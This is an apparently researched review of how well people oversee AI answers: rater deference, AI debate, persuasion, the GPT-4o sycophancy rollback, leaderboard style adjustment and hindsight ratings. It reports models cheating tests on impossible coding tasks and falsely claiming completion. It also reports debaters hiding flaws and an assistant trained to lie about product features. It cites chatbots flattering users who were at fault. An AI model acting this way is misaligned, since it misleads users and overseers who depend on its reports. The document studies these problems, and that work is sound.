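In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave the probability that each option was right, then questioned GPT-3.5 and gave a new probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before they questioned it.

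Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Some participants could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the model in ways that another AI could successfully imitate, but the offer made no measurable difference.

Reading both arguments made people defer less. The researchers measured deference by the rise in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability a person gives to the model's answer. The log-odds rose by 1.60 without the arguments and by 1.07 with them. Someone who began at 50% would end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them.

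The arguments also made people more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. People without the arguments gave somewhat better probability estimates, because people who trust a model that is right three times out of four will usually be right.

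Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether judgements are useful for training. A rater who accepted every answer in this study would be 75% accurate, but a developer could not use those judgements to find any mistakes. Help that makes raters more accurate only when the model is wrong may therefore be valuable even if it hardly changes overall accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself or combined information from its answers to several questions. The tutorial had encouraged this by suggesting that people restart the conversation and ask again, because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes.

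The researchers also tried to use these methods to improve an AI's answers. They gave GPT-3.5 one participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. It normally answered 75% of these questions correctly. Its best result was 84.9%, when it imitated a participant who had held very long conversations. The extra text may have helped by giving the model more room to reason, so the result doesn't show that the participant had found a better way to check answers.

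### Checking answers online

In the second study, people had more time and could use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten researched the questions without AI help. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

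| What people had besides web search | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and points to research | 73% | 6 points |
| Nothing | 73% | 12 points |

The three averages are almost the same, but the spreads differ. Among the ten people without AI help, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the other 106 people, and two scored 50% and 58%. Most people who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to GPT-4 itself. If each person had a 74% chance of being right on every question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread in the first row suggests that people tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if they were following the same model.

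Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the study, where people could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so confirming some of them is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

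Another possible reason is that the questions GPT-4 gets wrong are also the ones on which a web search misleads people. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing confidence in the same wrong answer between people who had seen GPT-4 recommend it and people who had not. The group that worked without AI was too small for a convincing comparison.

The list of points to research did not help, and in the first wave people who received it did slightly worse (72% compared with 74%). Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a beginner in a useful direction. An AI assistant for raters therefore has to identify the points worth checking, and a model that doesn't detect its own mistake may fail to do this.

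Recchia and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best researchers had worked. The trained version was no more accurate than GPT-4o was when asked the questions directly.

### The knowledge that raters bring

An influential earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while talking to an unreliable language model. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, both on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and on questions about a long text.

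Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a simpler possible explanation for the results on the factual questions. People may have answered the questions they already knew the answers to and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Conversations that ended in right answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

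Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, while the model has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly. Alone, the person scores 55%. If they answer the questions they know and copy the model's answers to the rest, they score 79%, and they don't need to detect any of the model's mistakes to do so. If the model can correctly answer every question the person can, this strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

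Conversation length is only indirect evidence of this strategy, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. The reanalysis also found no such pattern for the questions about a long text, so that part of Bowman's result needs another explanation.

Research on other kinds of work fits the more cautious view. Recchia and colleagues cite Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better alone, the pair usually did worse than the AI.

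### Debate as a remedy

Debate between two AI systems could help a human judge if lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can point out their flaws. Reading arguments for both options, as in Recchia's first study, is like a debate in which each side speaks once, without replying to the other.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates with one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates helped more. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges had not read, although the debaters could show them short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

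In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about 7 points. A single AI adviser lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%. Accuracy hardly changed when the adviser agreed with what people already believed.

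#### The choice of comparison

The single adviser in these comparisons is usually a weak baseline for debate. In Michael's experiment, the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would score 50%. A real model argues for its own best answer. If that answer is right 90% of the time, a judge could beat the 84% accuracy from Michael's debates by always accepting it.

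This harder comparison is called open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern model in which any oversight method had outperformed open consultancy. In a 2024 study that used weak language models as judges, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. But debate helped when the stronger model was wrong, just as the two arguments helped in Recchia's study when the model was wrong.

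Experiments with AI judges may not predict how people will respond. One piece of evidence is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a preprint from October 2026. If this difference holds more widely, tests that replace people with weak models could underestimate how useful debate is. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates and found that judges became more accurate, but those judges were also language models.

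### Arguments whose flaw is hard to find

A debate exposes a false argument only if the honest side can locate the mistake. In experiments at OpenAI in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by giving long arguments with a flaw that was hard to find.

Suppose an argument has 20 steps and each seems 95% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is only 36%, so an honest debater can reasonably say the argument is probably wrong. But if a single step is faulty and the judge checks one at random, they will find the mistake only 5% of the time. To the judge, an honest debater who can't identify the faulty step may look much like a dishonest one raising doubts about a sound argument.

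Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which makes it harder for the opponent to change what its words meant. This is difficult to test with human debaters because nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind. According to AISI, more recent experiments with human debaters, such as Michael's, have not used cross-examination.

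In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different method called prover–estimator debate. One AI system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and a second estimates the probability that each is true, so the second system doesn't have to know exactly where the mistake is. The method requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. AISI's research agenda lists the method as untested and suggests trying it with people.

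### Persuasion by current models

Debate also assumes that judges are easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, gives reason to doubt that people reliably notice when a persuasive conversation partner is wrong. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with people, mostly about policy. The systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much more recent than those in the studies of debate.

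Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with AI increased donations by 21 pence, while conversations with professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

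The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Confident wording did not explain the advantage, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than people did.

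Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These comparisons don't prove that adding claims causes persuasion, and averaging over groups makes the relationship look stronger than it would be for individuals.

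When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for preference data, because a rater's choice is recorded before any later change of mind.

The study measured attitudes towards policies, which have no correct answer, and nobody asked participants to find errors, so it doesn't show that raters would fail to check a factual answer. But it suggests that experiments on debate should limit how many claims each side can make, so that the judge has time to examine them.

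### Tasks without known answers

All the experiments on accuracy depend on an answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses tasks that have no answer key and that people systematically misjudge. Its main example is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe. Scientists have shared mistaken judgements for decades. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Later experiments corrected that mistake, but people who wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

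The paper argues that AI-written research could contain mistakes harder to notice than those of human researchers. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the others. Some of the remaining mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make. In one example, an AI agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

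Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a system is safe. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but they may add almost nothing if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Debate and similar methods break a large question into smaller ones, but according to the paper, they have no good way to combine the answers when the uncertainties are related.

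This paper is an argument, not an experiment. One of its four authors, Geoffrey Irving, also helped to invent debate. As evidence about recent systems, it reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Neither figure measures how often a model misleads a careful reviewer, and the paper acknowledges that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

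### Applying the results to newer models

The percentages in these experiments come from particular models and questions. Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, and Recchia's participants judged GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions. They may also contradict themselves less often, which would make the strategy that worked best in Recchia's first study less effective. Raters may have changed too, because many now use AI every day.

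The older studies still show what can go wrong. If true answers and merely convincing ones earn the same reward, training will not favour the truth, however capable the model is. People's tendency to defer to a source that is usually right also predates language models. The strength of these effects today is unknown, and measuring it requires questions that current models still get wrong but experts can answer confidently. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using research problems that were solved after a model's training data ended.

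Raters' objections can also become less informative as models become more accurate. Suppose a rater accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, three-quarters of the answers the rater rejects are wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time, only about 16% are, so a developer who trained on those rejections would mostly penalise correct answers.

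## User ratings and long-term outcomes in deployed systems

Companies collect ratings from people while they use a product, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two responses side by side. These users can find out whether an answer helped. For example, someone who asks a chatbot why their bread came out flat can follow the advice and see whether the next loaf rises. Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions and never learn whether the answers were useful.

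### How users differ from paid raters

Users know what they meant by a question and have a reason to care about the answer. In 2025 the comparison site LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, started rankings of AI-generated video in which several people could vote on the same pair of videos. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes a separate category that counts only votes by the person who wrote the prompt.

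But users also decide when to rate. Arena (2026), as the site is now called, reports more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about 12 votes for every 100 conversations, even though the site exists to collect votes. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like a new, more flattering style and half dislike it. If one in ten of those who like it presses thumbs-up and one in fifty of those who dislike it presses thumbs-down, 83% of the ratings will be positive.

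Some users vote for reasons unrelated to quality. LMArena discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, just under 4% of the total. It also limits how often a popular prompt can count, which removes about another 10%.

The user's biggest advantage over a paid rater is that the user can learn how the advice turned out. Ratings collected through buttons mostly don't reflect this, because the buttons appear directly under the response and people tend to press them before trying the advice.

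### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company published two accounts within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is longer and more tentative about the cause.

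OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

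Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but invented numbers can show how the changes could favor flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point below a frank one on the main signal, and each of three changes raises the flattering response's score by 0.4 points. The frank response still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering one is 0.2 points ahead.

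Before launch, the model did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the positive test results and the testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the model.

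The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had trained the model to produce. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model scores higher in both training and the trial.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

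- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before release.

This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. The company published no controlled comparison, such as the same update trained with and without the thumbs data. The episode is therefore good evidence that immediate approval from users can fail to reveal a serious fault, but weaker evidence that training on the thumbs data caused the fault.

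OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, though neither account explains how it would measure this. Outsiders still know little about how companies use such ratings. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it may train on chats with user feedback, without specifying how much that feedback counts.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Ratings from a live product can show that people like flattering advice, but not how the advice affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). Their 2025 preprint of the same title reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people.

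The researchers first checked how often 11 models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models included GPT-4o and others from the same period, so current ones may behave differently.

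In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. The table shows how the approving version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving one:

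| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the response | Would ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

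People preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologise. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving advice.

Neither the tone of a reply nor its supposed author significantly changed how much it influenced participants' judgement. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it, but being wary of AI advice apparently doesn't protect people from its influence.

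The difference in rated quality is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, its margin of error suggests that a person who chatted with the approving model would give a higher rating than one who chatted with the disapproving model about 59% of the time. But training can magnify a small preference. If users chose an approving response over a disapproving one 59% of the time, a reward model would score the approving response about 0.36 points higher. With a penalty weight of 0.1 in the RLHF objective, the ideal trained model would then multiply the odds of the approving response over the disapproving one by almost 40.

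People may find flattery more attractive when they have a personal stake. The raters in Bharadwaj's study judged responses to other people's prompts and chose the more agreeable version only about half the time. However, the two studies used very different texts, so this is only a possibility.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear whether approval made people surer of themselves, disapproval made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some of the people who became more confident may have been right to. The "dependence" in the title refers mainly to people's stated intention, after one conversation, to use the AI again. The researchers did not follow up to see whether they did, or whether they apologised.

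Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real-world conversations with Claude. Users gave favourable ratings to conversations in which their beliefs, values or actions came to fit reality less well.

### Adjusting public rankings for style

A developer can also rise in a public ranking by making responses more pleasing. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena's ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference. LMArena also changed its rules for developers.

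The site had begun to correct for style the year before. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the regression behind this adjustment measures a difference in length:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The same formula applies to the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for any kind of formatting. When it left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because responses with lists tend to be longer.

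The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The new ranking isn't necessarily the true order of quality, because the same thing can make a response both longer and better. LMSYS gives the example of working through a problem step by step, and planned randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

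Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, using a language model to label the tone of each response. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone lowered the rank of Grok-3 and Meta's experimental model and raised that of Claude 3.7. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, by a smaller margin, which Arena attributes to users asking the chatbot to make fun of them. A single weight for tone applies the same adjustment whether the tone is a fault or what the user asked for.

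None of this removes sycophancy, since a short, plain response can still tell people that they were right, and none of it detects false statements that users didn't notice. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that includes factual accuracy (*Product Changelog*, 2026). It labelled more than 2 million claims from real conversations and combined the results with users' votes, giving accuracy a weight of 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* says this is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high, and that the weight isn't higher because the checking is pedantic and doesn't always match what people find useful. Arena had to judge how much accuracy should matter, because votes alone couldn't determine the weight.

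Later that month Arena also began ranking models automatically, using reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. Any preference for length or cheerfulness in those votes could carry over to the automatic rankings.

### Rating a response after seeing what happened

Developers could instead ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rater who judges a response immediately is predicting how things will turn out, and that the response itself can distort the prediction. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

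The test used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which of three products have it. Buying a product without the feature is worth −1 to the customer, and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying a product with the feature is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable product.

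Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. A television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. If the assistant claims that a television has 8K and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Immediate ratings will therefore be higher for the lie, but ratings given after the customer has seen the television will be higher for the honest answer, because the purchase turned out to be worth −1.

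A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings used to train the assistant. When it gave ratings before the simulated outcome, the assistant's ratings rose during training while the real value to customers fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim features that products lacked. When it gave ratings after the simulated outcome, ratings and value rose together.

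The researchers then had 200 people use the trained assistants, half with each version. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
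| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Similarly, OpenAI's user trial gave it no reason to hold back the GPT-4o update.

The training used no human ratings, and the assistants were small models that are now old. The people in the final test spent no real money, so the study did not measure real outcomes. It covers a task where the facts are in a table and one of them determines whether the customer got what they needed. Training on the shop task had little effect on sycophancy elsewhere. On a general sycophancy test, where lower is better, the model scored 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

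Liang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate simulator doesn't give the assistant an incentive to lie, as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant said. It would still reward the wrong advice, though. Predicting whether a friendship will survive if someone refuses to apologise is much harder than looking up the resolution of a television.

Measuring real outcomes would avoid that problem, and some companies already have the data. An online shop records which purchases its customers return, and it could ask for a rating a few weeks after the chat instead of at the end. Luck would affect these ratings, because good advice sometimes turns out badly, but it should largely average out over many customers because it does not depend on how persuasive the response was. Self-selection is a more serious problem, because customers whom the assistant misled may have stopped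 using the shop by then, and most of those who answer would be satisfied.

Even a late rating comes only from the user. In the disputes Cheng's participants described, the advice also affected another person, and a user who never apologises may not find out what an apology would have changed. To measure those effects, researchers would have to assign users to different kinds of advice and later ask both people in each dispute how the relationship was going.
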